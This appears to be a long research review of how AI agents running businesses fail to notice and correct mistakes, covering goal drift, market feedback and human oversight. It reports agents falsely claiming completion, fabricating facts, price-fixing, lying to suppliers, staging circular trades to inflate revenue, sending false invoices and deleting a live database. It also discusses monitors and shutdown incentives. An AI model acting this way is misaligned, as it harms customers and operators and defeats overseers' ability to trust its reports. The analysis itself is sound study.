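*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) repeated Staw's experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini and found no escalation of commitment. When the first investment had gone badly, the model gave the division that had received it $4.65 million of the next $20 million if the model had made the first choice itself, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. Both are about a quarter of the money, compared with about 65% for Staw's students who had made the first choice themselves.

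The results varied widely with the model's role. When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of runs, compared with 46.2% when one was only an adviser. Barkett and colleagues also had the model play a finance executive who had championed the failing division for over two decades, held stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce while paying for a child's college education. In that role, it gave the division 69% of the money on average. We can't attribute this result to past investment alone, because the prompt changed many things at once and the stock options gave the character a financial reason to favour the division.

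Other evidence is also mixed. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found no sunk-cost effect in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B under any condition. But *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing with failing projects when the description mentioned money already spent.

Famous experiments are also hard to repeat on models that have probably read about them. Bose tested whether gpt-oss-120B would agree with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer. It never did when the prompt presented the task as routine, but it did 83% of the time when the prompt named the classic experiment. Barkett's scenario kept recognisable details of Staw's original, including its 1967 date, so o4-mini may have shown restraint partly because it knew what the experiment was about.

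The results on roles are probably the most useful for operators. An agent that is told it is a devoted founder, or is paired with a peer running on the same model, may keep a bad plan that it would have dropped under a plainer instruction.

### Quitting early and stopping late

Agents also abandon work that they could have finished. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents handled cases on behalf of patients, and all 87 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs ended before it reached the limit on actions. Agents often reported that a case was complete when it wasn't. Gemini's success rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5% when the researchers supplied a verified route to the solution, which nobody can do for the manager of a new business. Gemini therefore stopped early more because it didn't know what to do next than because it was generally unwilling to continue.

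Early quitting varies greatly between models. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), which had agents build whole software projects, found that Qwen3-Thinking declared the work finished too early in 49% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did. GPT-5 left 84.5% of its tasks unfinished, often because it stopped to wait for guidance. If nobody answers, such an agent will sit idle even when rent is due. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a more extreme case in which Qwen3.7 Max wrote down a hypothesis and announced after about 65 seconds that it was stopping, without having run an experiment.

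*Termination Lag* (2026) found that coding agents often kept working after they had solved a problem, and sometimes broke a correct solution.

Training can move an agent from giving up too early to persisting too long. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on example runs of different lengths. Agents trained on the shortest examples persisted too little. Those trained on the longest recovered better from setbacks, but they also tinkered with working solutions, and in one failed run the agent repeated the same wrong diagnosis several times. On one task, agents trained on shorter examples succeeded in five of eight attempts, compared with three of eight for those trained on the longest. The sample is small, but it suggests that general persistence doesn't make up for not knowing when to persist. Lee, Hwang and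 colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, also found that persistence doubled the rate at which four models broke documented rules, from 29.2% to 58.3%, on tasks that they couldn't finish otherwise.

### False beliefs in the AI Village

In the AI Village, run by the research initiative AI Digest, several models pursue shared goals in public, often for weeks. According to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, each agent has its own computer and memory files, and the agents communicate by group chat, email and shared documents.

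While the agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 reported a nonexistent 93-person contact list. According to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the other agents accepted the claim and the group wasted more than eight hours on it. Asking to see the list would have been enough to correct the mistake.

AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how a mistaken claim by Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the charity Heifer International grew, over tens of emails, into a statement that the charity had validated the agents' tool and was deploying it globally. A Claude Opus agent's notes contained both Sonnet's claim and a record that the charity had rejected the tool, and the harness included these notes in every prompt. AI Digest found no sign in the agents' reasoning that they intended to lie. For a shop, then, adding a correct figure to the notes may not be enough,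 and someone has to delete the old one or mark it as wrong.

Agents in the Village do sometimes notice their mistakes. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an observer's account, describes Sonnet 4.5 announcing that it would answer a question a reader had left on its blog. The question was on Opus's blog, as Opus had mentioned in the chat 12 minutes earlier. Within a quarter of an hour, after failing to find the question, Sonnet told the others that it had discovered its fourth "false completion". It caught this error quickly, but discovering the earlier ones apparently hadn't prevented it.

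A running count can also strengthen a false belief, because an agent that has recorded many instances of a pattern may see an ordinary message as the next one. In August 2026, GLM-5.2 warned Claude Opus 4.6 about a person who was asking for play money, and called the request the 58th instance of a known pattern of pressure. The blogger floomf2653 presents the exchange in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions* as a case of two agents confirming each other's misreading.

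The Village shows that agents can hold false beliefs for many hours even when they have search tools, notes and colleagues. It is not a controlled experiment, though, and observers tend to write about its most striking incidents.

### Goal drift

An agent may also lose sight of its goal while adapting its plan. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulated investment fund. They told an agent to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, for example, while emails and news articles pressed it to maximise profit. The two goals required different shares, so its purchases showed which goal it was following. The main score was

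drift = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ_b is the fraction of the available budget that the agent put into stocks matching its goal in a run without pressure, and φ_e is the same fraction in the test. If the fraction falls from 80% to 60%, the drift score is 0.2. If it doesn't fall, the score is zero.

When the goal was profit and the instruction was plain, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A more emphatic instruction reduced drift significantly, but even then agents had more trouble when they had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more they drifted afterwards, mainly by failing to sell shares they already held. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best and made no wrong purchases in 240 runs. Similarly, a kiosk agent told to raise cash over the summer and then go back to serving cheap lunches might keep its summer prices.

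Newer models resist direct pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same simulation, and none of the newer models drifted over 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. The models then took over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the original goal, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. In a hospital simulation, most models recovered after the same kind of takeover, so the effect depends on the task. Still, if an operator replaces a failing model but keeps its history, the new model may continue the old one's mistakes.

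### Which causes have been tested?

The best-supported explanation for failed self-correction is that agents continue the patterns in their own history. Arike and colleagues tested this against another explanation, that agents drift as they get further from the original instruction. They first replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most drift scores fell substantially, so distance can't be the main cause. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its past replies with nonsense, and drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. They call this second result only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. The experiments with dead ends and takeovers also changed the agent's history, and their results support the same explanation. *UltraHorizon* (2025) describes a similar "in-context locking", in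 which agents get stuck on early assumptions, but its evidence comes from reading failed runs and from a decline in the variety of GLM-4.5's output over time.

Researchers have partly tested the idea that agents agree with whoever spoke last. Menon and colleagues gave agents one goal in the operator's standing instructions and the opposite goal in a later user message. GPT-5.1 followed the standing instructions in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user. Xiao and Yu's experiment with wrong suggestions also shows that a user can mislead an agent. Neither experiment changed the order of the messages, so neither shows that agents follow a message because it came last.

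Training agents to finish tasks is a plausible cause, but experiments support only part of this explanation. The comparison of example lengths shows that training data can change how long an agent persists, but not that rewarding finished tasks teaches agents to claim success too soon. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found that in tasks with a simulated body, 65–88% of false reports of success came before the agent had made any progress. This is consistent with a habit of claiming success too soon, but doesn't show what caused the habit.

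How much lost or distorted notes contribute to agents' failures is mostly conjecture. In *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of long-term personal assistants, adding missing facts rescued some stalled tasks, so missing information does cause some failures. Reminders could get an agent to restart an action without getting the work done in time. To test distorted notes directly, researchers could plant one false sentence in an agent's notes, change nothing else, and count how many sessions pass before the agent removes it.

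### Do stronger models correct themselves better?

Some evidence suggests that today's agents do notice and correct mistaken plans. Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell by 15 points after a wrong suggestion, while the larger Claude models' accuracy did not fall. Newer models also resist goal drift under direct pressure better than older ones. In the AI Village, Opus 4.5 completed 15 chess matches and the older Sonnet 3.7 completed eight. AI Digest attributes the difference to Opus 4.5's more reliable and effective actions.

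But the improvement isn't general. GPT-5.6 Sol lost almost as much accuracy as its smaller relative Luna, and a dead end affected Opus 5 about twice as much as Sonnet 5. Barkan's team found that newer Claude models predicted their own success better, but saw no such trend among the GPT and Llama models. Models that reason at length before answering predicted their success no better than models that don't. Resistance to one kind of error may depend more on how a developer trains its models than on their overall ability. None of these comparisons includes GPT-6 Astra, so the newest models could differ.

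A stronger model might also defend a wrong plan more skilfully. Qwen3.5's repeated forecasts reinforced its optimistic plan, though weaker models may do the same. In one of Kaddour's programming tasks, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success before work began and correctly identified the main risk. After reading a plausible solution, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the solution failed. If stronger models make more convincing mistakes, reviewers will find them harder to catch, even if there are fewer of them. To test this, researchers would have to give strong and weak models the same mistaken plan and measure how often they abandon it and how often they persuade a reviewer that it is sound.

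## What does market feedback correct, and what does it miss?

An agent that convinces itself and its reviewers that a bad plan is sound still has to find customers. A market can correct the agent's mistake in two ways. The agent may change the plan after learning from sales, prices and complaints. If it doesn't, the venture eventually runs out of money and competitors serve its customers instead.

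An agent can learn from market signals only if it responds to them. In Vending-Bench Arena, a version of Andon Labs' simulation, several agents run vending machines at the same location, and customers almost always buy the cheapest option. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 charged far more for a Coke than its competitors and refused to lower the price even when sales stopped. In its notes, the model justified this as "premium positioning".

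A seller also can't tell from falling sales what is wrong. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished customers who leave from customers who complain. Those who leave cost the firm money without giving a reason, whereas those who complain can identify the fault. But a seller can ignore even a precise complaint, as Anthropic's shopkeeping agent did when it kept its price for Coke Zero.

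### Selection without good reasoning

Running out of money stops even an agent that learns nothing. The economist Armen Alchian built a general argument on this in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that firms can't know in advance which decision will earn the most, so saying that they maximise profit explains little. But only firms that make profits survive in the long run, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, everyone still driving is on that road, although none of them knew about the petrol. If the stations moved to another road, different travellers would get through.

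The survivors therefore look as if they had reasoned well. But they only needed a plan that makes a profit against the competitors they face, not the best possible plan.

A group of coffee kiosks shows how well this can work. Suppose half of them have a sound plan that earns $20 a day on average, and half have a mistaken plan that loses $20 a day. Daily results vary with a standard deviation of $200, and a kiosk closes when its cash reaches zero. If we treat the cash balance as a continuous random walk, the chance that a kiosk is still open after t days is

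S(t) = Φ((x + μt) / (σ√t)) − exp(−2μx/σ²) · Φ((μt − x) / (σ√t))

Here x is the starting cash, μ the average daily profit, σ the standard deviation, and Φ(z) the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Days of trading | Sound plan, $2,000 at the start | Mistaken plan, $2,000 at the start | Mistaken plan, $8,000 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% open | 33% open | nearly all open |
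| 300 | 87% open | 5% open | 64% open |

After 300 days, about 95% of the surviving kiosks that started with $2,000 have a sound plan, although no agent has learned anything. But bad luck has closed 13% of the kiosks with sound plans, and nearly every kiosk with a mistaken plan has lost all its money. Selection improves the population of kiosks because individual ones fail, so it does little to help an operator who owns just one.

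When most plans are bad, surviving for a few months is also weak evidence that a plan is sound. If only ten kiosks in a hundred had a sound plan, about nine of those and 30 of the others would still be open after 100 days. Alchian thought that the more uncertain the world is, the more often profits go to the bold and lucky instead of the careful.

More starting money keeps a mistaken plan going for longer, as the last column of the table shows. An operator who tops up the account can keep it going indefinitely, as a company may do when it runs a loss-making shop for research. While outside funding lasts, a venture's survival shows only that its backers are willing to pay. Funding a loss isn't always a mistake, because investors may expect income that hasn't arrived yet. Uber, founded in 2009, made its first annual operating profit in 2023.

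Another economist, Sidney Winter, objected in 1964 that selection works only if successful firms grow and keep doing whatever made them successful. AI agents may meet this condition better than human firms, since an operator can copy a profitable agent's model, harness and notes exactly. But selection also needs variety. If a thousand operators give the same model the same instructions, their shops may all make the same mistake, and there will be few better shops to replace them. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper and its AI manager shared blind spots in a similar way.

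### How long do human firms last?

Most new human firms don't last either. In the United States, about a fifth of new private-sector workplaces close within a year, about half within five years, and about two thirds within ten, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In the United Kingdom, around two in five new registered businesses survive for five years, according to the Office for National Statistics.

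A business that closes hasn't always failed, because some owners retire, sell up or take a better job. Brian Headd, an economist at the US Small Business Administration, found in 2003 that owners described about a third of closed businesses as successful at the time of closure.

The real ventures run by agents are too few and too young to compare with these figures. In simulations, bankruptcy rates ranged from about a ninth of runs in E-Commerce Bench to just over half in CEO-Bench, so some were lower than the human rate and some were higher. We can learn little about agents from this comparison, because the designers decided how harsh each simulated market would be.

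If half of all new businesses run by people are still open after five years, a market can take years to close a weak one. An agent running such a business can spend a great deal of its operator's money in that time.

### When sales mislead

An agent that reads its accounts carefully may still draw the wrong conclusion, partly because of timing. A seller that gives customers 30 days to pay records income on delivery but can't spend it until they pay, so it may show a profit in the week it runs out of cash. Costs can also arrive late, as returns, refunds or cancelled subscriptions.

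Early sales can also be mistaken for lasting demand. Suppose two kiosks each sell 100 sandwiches in their first week. One has 20 regulars who come every day from Monday to Friday, and the other has 100 people who wanted to see a shop run by an AI. The second kiosk will soon run out of curious people, but both have taken in the same amount of money. The agent therefore can't tell them apart from a bank balance and has to record who comes back. The craze for tungsten cubes in Anthropic's office was a similar case, since an order placed as a joke is weak evidence of what people will want next month.

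When an agent has few visitors, making no sales proves little about its product. The seven agents that Bottleneck Labs set to earn money attracted 11 genuine visitors between them. If each visitor buys with probability r, the chance of no sales is (1 − r)¹¹, which stays above 5% for any r up to about 24%. Even 6% would be a very good rate for most online shops. An agent would need about 150 visitors without a sale to rule out a rate of 2% by the same standard. Agents that can't attract visitors therefore can't find out whether their product is any good.

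An agent's accounts leave out some of the harm it does to people who take no part in its transactions, which economists call a negative externality. Sending 2,797 emails cost Bottleneck Labs' agents almost nothing, but if each email took 30 seconds to read and delete, together they used up about 23 hours of other people's time. The agent running on Qwen 3.8 sent 50 invoices, averaging $247, to people who had ordered nothing. If one recipient had paid by mistake, that agent would have been the only one of the seven with outside revenue, and its accounts would have recorded the deception as a success.

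### Does competition reward honesty?

Vending-Bench Arena shows what happens when agents with different standards of conduct compete. Each agent runs its own machine for a simulated year, and the agents can email one another, trade goods and send money. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the agents know that their competitors are AIs, but human names hide which model runs which machine. Agents can report unfair behaviour to the management, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) explains that every report in the July round received the same automatic reply and led to no action.

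Press accounts of the Arena seem to conflict because some of the results they report come from Andon Labs' single-player test. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that GPT-5.5 was "basically clean" and won its round simply by charging less. Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in the single-player test and came second in the July Arena round, but TechRepublic describes it as setting that record in competition while breaking 11 truces with its rivals. The difference between the two tests also matters for the April results, because Opus 4.7 earned more than GPT-5.5 when each played alone, as The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* noted, but less when they competed.

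| Arena round in 2026 | Result | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 invented quotes from other suppliers; GPT-5.5 quoted real prices |
| May | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 beat Claude Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 joined in price-fixing but showed no other deception |
| June | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat Claude Fable 5 | Fable 5 started every price-fixing agreement |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 | Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one |
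| September | GPT-6 Sol won with $10,530; Opus 5.5 made $8,094 and Grok 4.7 made $7,930 | No price-fixing; all three deceived suppliers |

Until September, the worst-behaved agents tended not to win. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was the only agent to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs, yet finished behind both competitors. Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

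That result doesn't show that honesty caused the win, because the models also differ in skill. Opus 4.8 lost in May because of ordinary business mistakes. Andon Labs found that it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 and often left its machine mostly empty. The winners also behaved badly. According to Andon Labs' April account, GPT-5.5 had taken part in price cartels, although it refused every such proposal in June. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). When customers choose the cheapest drink, a price one cent lower wins nearly all the sales.

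The number of broken truces is a poor measure of harm. In these truces, competitors agree not to undercut each other, which is illegal in the United States. A seller who breaks such a truce lowers the price for customers, so the harm lies mainly in making the agreement. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 proposed or joined such a truce in each of its six games.

Refunds are a clearer test, because refusing them takes money directly from customers. TechRepublic reports that over six games, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. That is about $109 a game for Sol, or 1.5% of its final balance. Sol could easily afford to be fair, but the simulation does not appear to have rewarded it for doing so.

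The September round gives more support to the view that deception pays. GPT-6 Sol, the first GPT model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers, won three of the four games. In a single-player run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. Opus 5.5 then falsely told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00. The new supplier matched that price, which cut the cost of each can by about a quarter, though a real wholesaler might have asked to see an invoice.

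Yet GPT-6 Astra never lied in Andon Labs' tests and has the highest single-player score. The Arena results are consistent with the idea that competition rewards low costs and attractive prices, however an agent achieves them. Misconduct becomes unprofitable only if somebody it harms can detect it and respond. To measure how much agents gain by lying, Andon Labs would have to enter the same model twice, instruct only one copy not to lie, and compare their balances over many games.

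### Selling coffee to each other

Firms in a real economy also buy from and sell to one another. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers, each run by an AI agent. Researchers at Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA built the simulation. Every firm starts with $7,000 and tries to earn as much as it can in 90 simulated days. The model being tested runs one roaster, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 normally runs the other five firms. Beans go stale, invoices fall due and one farmer often delivers late, which the agents have to discover for themselves.

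Sonnet 5.5 earned an average of $15,925 and GPT-6 Astra $14,369 over three runs each, but the results varied too much to say which of the two is better. Claude Opus 5.5 came third with $5,577. Three of the eight models earned less than a fixed-rule program, which made $3,163.

Sonnet's profit came partly from hard bargaining. It offered farmers an average of 15% less than they asked, and paid about $4 a kilo for beans that cost other models $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues describe its lead as largely a transfer from the farmers. A firm's profit can therefore rise even when what it offers customers doesn't improve.

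No agent traded with or messaged the rival roaster in these runs. Sugiura's team then ran a 30-day test in which both roasters had to reach $20,000 in revenue or face replacement. Without a revenue target, no model had earned that much in 30 days. The team also told the agent that profit was irrelevant and that it could choose its own methods.

GPT-6 Astra, running one of two coffee roasters, proposed on the first day that the firms sell each other 30 kilos of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilo. Each would record a $30,000 sale, and neither would need any money because the debts would cancel. When another copy of Astra ran the rival, the two made such a trade in every run, at about 60 times the market price. Sonnet 5.5, as the rival, refused and replied that the revenue would have no economic substance.

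A profit target of $8,000 led to a similar scheme that exploited an accounting rule. A firm records income when it delivers goods, but the goods it buys count as an asset until it uses or sells them. Two Astra agents sold each other one kilo of unroasted beans, which had cost about $7, for $12,000. Each recorded a profit of

$12,000 − $7 = $11,993

and kept a kilo of beans on its books at $12,000. One of them later turned down real orders from both retailers because filling them would have used up the expensive kilo.

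The researchers ran this test with and without a rule that lowers the recorded value of leftover stock to its recent market price. The rule would cancel the profit on the beans when the accounts close. The table shows the number of runs, out of three, in which the roasters made an inflated trade.

| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Profit target, no reduction in stock value | Profit target, stock reduced to market price |
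|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three runs are too few to show how common this fraud would be, and instructions to disregard everything except the target come close to encouraging it. Adding one sentence that either warned of an audit or forbade fraud ended the inflated trades, but the agents then pursued the target by other means, such as selling below cost.

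The larger concern with the schemes is that they make revenue unreliable as evidence. A sale is a useful signal because a customer has given up money for something they want. Revenue from a rival who receives the same amount in return doesn't show that anyone wanted the product, and neither does the $5 that one of Bottleneck Labs' agents paid itself. An operator who saw only the revenue would conclude that the roaster's plan was succeeding.

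### Errors that markets fix, and errors they reward

Markets are best at correcting errors in execution, because the cost often appears immediately. An agent that orders 300 sandwiches instead of 30 has a large bill and a lot of wasted food by the evening. Ordering too little, as the Stockholm café did under its second model, is harder to notice.

Market feedback exposes an agent's false belief only if the belief affects sales or costs. If an agent selling food in a building overestimates how many people are there, some of the food goes unsold. A false belief about the law may cost the agent nothing until a regulator or court steps in, so the agent could act on it and stay profitable for months.

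Poor strategies usually lose money eventually, but an agent may keep following one until the venture fails. Suppose an agent runs a kiosk and sells cheap coffee to attract sandwich customers. It can see that the kiosk is losing money without learning that hardly anyone buys both. It has to think of that explanation itself and check it against the sales records.

When conditions change, past success can delay the correction. A kiosk that had two good years before its largest tenant left may have $30,000 in the bank. If it now loses $40 a day, it could continue with its old plan for 750 days. A newer kiosk with $2,000 and the same daily loss would have to change or close within 50 days.

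When an agent has the wrong goal, market feedback makes the failure worse. Suppose a landlord wants cheap lunches for tenants but asks the agent running the lunch kiosk for profit, so the agent raises prices. The higher takings make the plan look successful and give the agent more money to continue it, and other operators may copy it.

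## What can human overseers correct, and when do they act too late?

The landlord needs a person to step in when the kiosk raises its prices. An overseer who knows the landlord wanted cheap lunches could spot the mistake on the first new price list. But the same overseer might approve fifty ordinary-looking orders without noticing that they are all too large, or might not check the accounts until the money is gone.

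### Approving each action

The most direct form of oversight is to require a person's approval before the harness carries out an action. Much of what we know about how people respond to these requests comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default asked for approval before each action until August 2026.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience turned approvals off entirely in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, though experienced users may also take on harder work that needs more correction. Users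 most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

The study also covered agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they did not. Anthropic cites other research with similar findings. Sarkar (2025) found that experienced developers were more likely to accept agent-written code, and a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and others (unrelated to Business Arena) found that agents in real use tended to be simple and supervised by people.

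People may approve an agent's request without reading it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests, though this doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. To test whether people catch the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

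These testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a shop owner would. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. It didn't report how often the check blocked harmless commands, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The fall in vigilance during a session is more convincing, because the testers' stakes were just as low at the start. However, hasty testers may have reached more requests and so accounted for more of the later decisions.

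Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, but only 3% of its requests for permission. This doesn't show that they judged plans well, because a plan gives people more to disagree with. Still, for a venture, it makes sense for an overseer to focus on a few large decisions. Someone who approves the kiosk's orders one at a time will probably never notice that the brochure figure is wrong, because an order for 40 sandwiches looks normal. A plan that begins "the building holds 900 people" would prompt them to ask whether that number is right.

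Human approval works best for rare and obviously strange requests. In its August 2025 safety report, Andon Labs describes customers who impersonated an employee and persuaded a vending-machine agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person had to complete every purchase. A reviewer also stopped an agent's email to MIT about licensing algorithms, which had little to do with the agent's job of selling snacks.

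Waiting for people also carries risks. Customers once wanted refunds, which Andon Labs' staff handled by hand, and the staff were slow to reply. After about half an hour, the agent acting as chief executive was describing the delay as an apocalypse and filling its files with useless notes and tasks.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Some damage happens too fast for a person to read a request and refuse it. PocketOS is a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a programming agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Some rental firms could no longer find bookings for customers arriving to collect their cars.

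In the cloud provider Railway's own account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. It treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem, and it had found an access key with much broader permissions than the work required. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, according to a copy of his post on Readwise. That was fast for a human, but it may still have taken more than sixty times as long as the deletion itself. The latest backup that Crane could recover was three months old.

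Railway had restored the data by 27 April, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports. Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletion commands sent by software took effect at once. Railway then made a more useful change by extending the 48 hours to those commands. With a delay like this, an overseer who didn't foresee the mistake can still undo it if they notice it within two days.

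Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion. Crane said he would never have stored the key had he known that it could delete live data. Asking for approval only when an action can't be undone has the same problem, because somebody has to know in advance which actions those are. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its February study were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take eight irreversible ones, few enough for a person to review properly, though a shop that emails customers all day would have many more.

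Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

### Spending limits

A spending limit works even when the overseer is asleep. If the kiosk agent can pay no more than $500 for an order without permission, it can't lose its starting capital on one bad purchase. It could still place 16 orders of $500 each, so the operator also needs a limit on total spending. Waiting for approval will sometimes delay a purchase, and a good bulk offer may expire in the meantime.

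A limit of this kind doesn't prevent slow losses. The kiosk that loses $40 a day never makes a single payment close to $500. The limit also doesn't restrict what the agent promises or gives away. One of Andon Labs' agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4, sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. He still had about $49,000 in credit, more than three times what all seven of Andon Labs' machines had sold by then, and no payment had left the business's account.

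During the same promotion, the agent accepted $40 for orders that would have cost about $493,000 to fill, including one for a Tesla Cybertruck. When somebody asked whether this was financially viable, the agent urgently asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. Andon Labs found that reminding agents about profit and feasibility often helped them resist customers' demands. So a simple question can correct an agent where a payment limit doesn't apply, if somebody asks it before the goods arrive.

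### Reviewing the record

If an overseer reviews the kiosk once a month, a mistake that begins at a random time will continue for about 15 days on average before the next review. At $40 a day, that costs $600. An overseer who checks only the balance may need several reviews to notice the mistake, because after a month the loss is barely distinguishable from bad luck. Reading the agent's notes and asking where the figure of 900 people came from can reveal the error at the first review.

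A person can't read everything an agent produces in a year, so Andon Labs has other models do much of the reading. One group of models watches the agents in real time and reports obvious misconduct. To save money, each monitor sees only short, overlapping stretches of messages. A monitor often can't tell whether an agent's statement is true. For example, an agent running on GPT-5 described in convincing detail a purchasing tool it didn't have. Andon Labs therefore also has a reasoning model search the agents' long histories for misbehaviour from time to time, in large overlapping pieces. Andon Labs gives no detection rate for either method, and a reviewing model may share the agent's blind spots.

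OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed, and sometimes each step looked acceptable although the whole sequence was not. OpenAI paused access to the model, then built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it until the user has reviewed it.

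When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI is describing its own product and gives no error rates, but its account shows that people can pause an agent, learn from its failures and restart it.

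OpenAI was able to wait, but a shop that pauses for several weeks still owes rent, and its food goes stale. Monitors of this kind also look mainly for broken rules, and an honest but mistaken business plan doesn't break any. Ordering lunch for 900 people is permitted and looks conscientious. To catch such a mistake, a monitor would need to be told to check the plan's assumptions as well as the agent's conduct.

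### Replacing the model or stopping the venture

Replacing the model can correct a habit specific to that model, as Andon Labs presumably hoped when it switched its café from Gemini to GPT-5.5. But the lease, the stock and the notes stay the same, so the new model may repeat the old one's mistakes. It is also hard to tell whether a replacement has helped, because sales over a few weeks vary so much by chance.

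Stopping the venture prevents most further losses, whatever their cause. It doesn't undo earlier losses, and the operator may still owe money to suppliers, staff and the landlord. If overseers wait for a victim to complain before stopping it, someone has already been harmed. Bottleneck Labs could void its agents' false invoices, but it couldn't give recipients back the time they spent dealing with them.

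### The off-switch game

Oversight also depends on whether an agent lets people stop it. Andon Labs said in August 2025 that none of its agents had refused maintenance or a shutdown. But in theory, an agent whose only goal is profit has a reason to resist, because a closed shop earns nothing. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when an agent would instead have a reason to allow a shutdown.

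In their model, the agent wants whatever its overseer wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the overseer decide. Suppose the kiosk agent is considering a one-year contract with a bakery. If the contract suits the landlord, it is worth $1,000 to her, and if not, it costs her $1,500. Let p be the agent's probability that it suits her. Signing immediately is worth

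1,000p − 1,500(1 − p)

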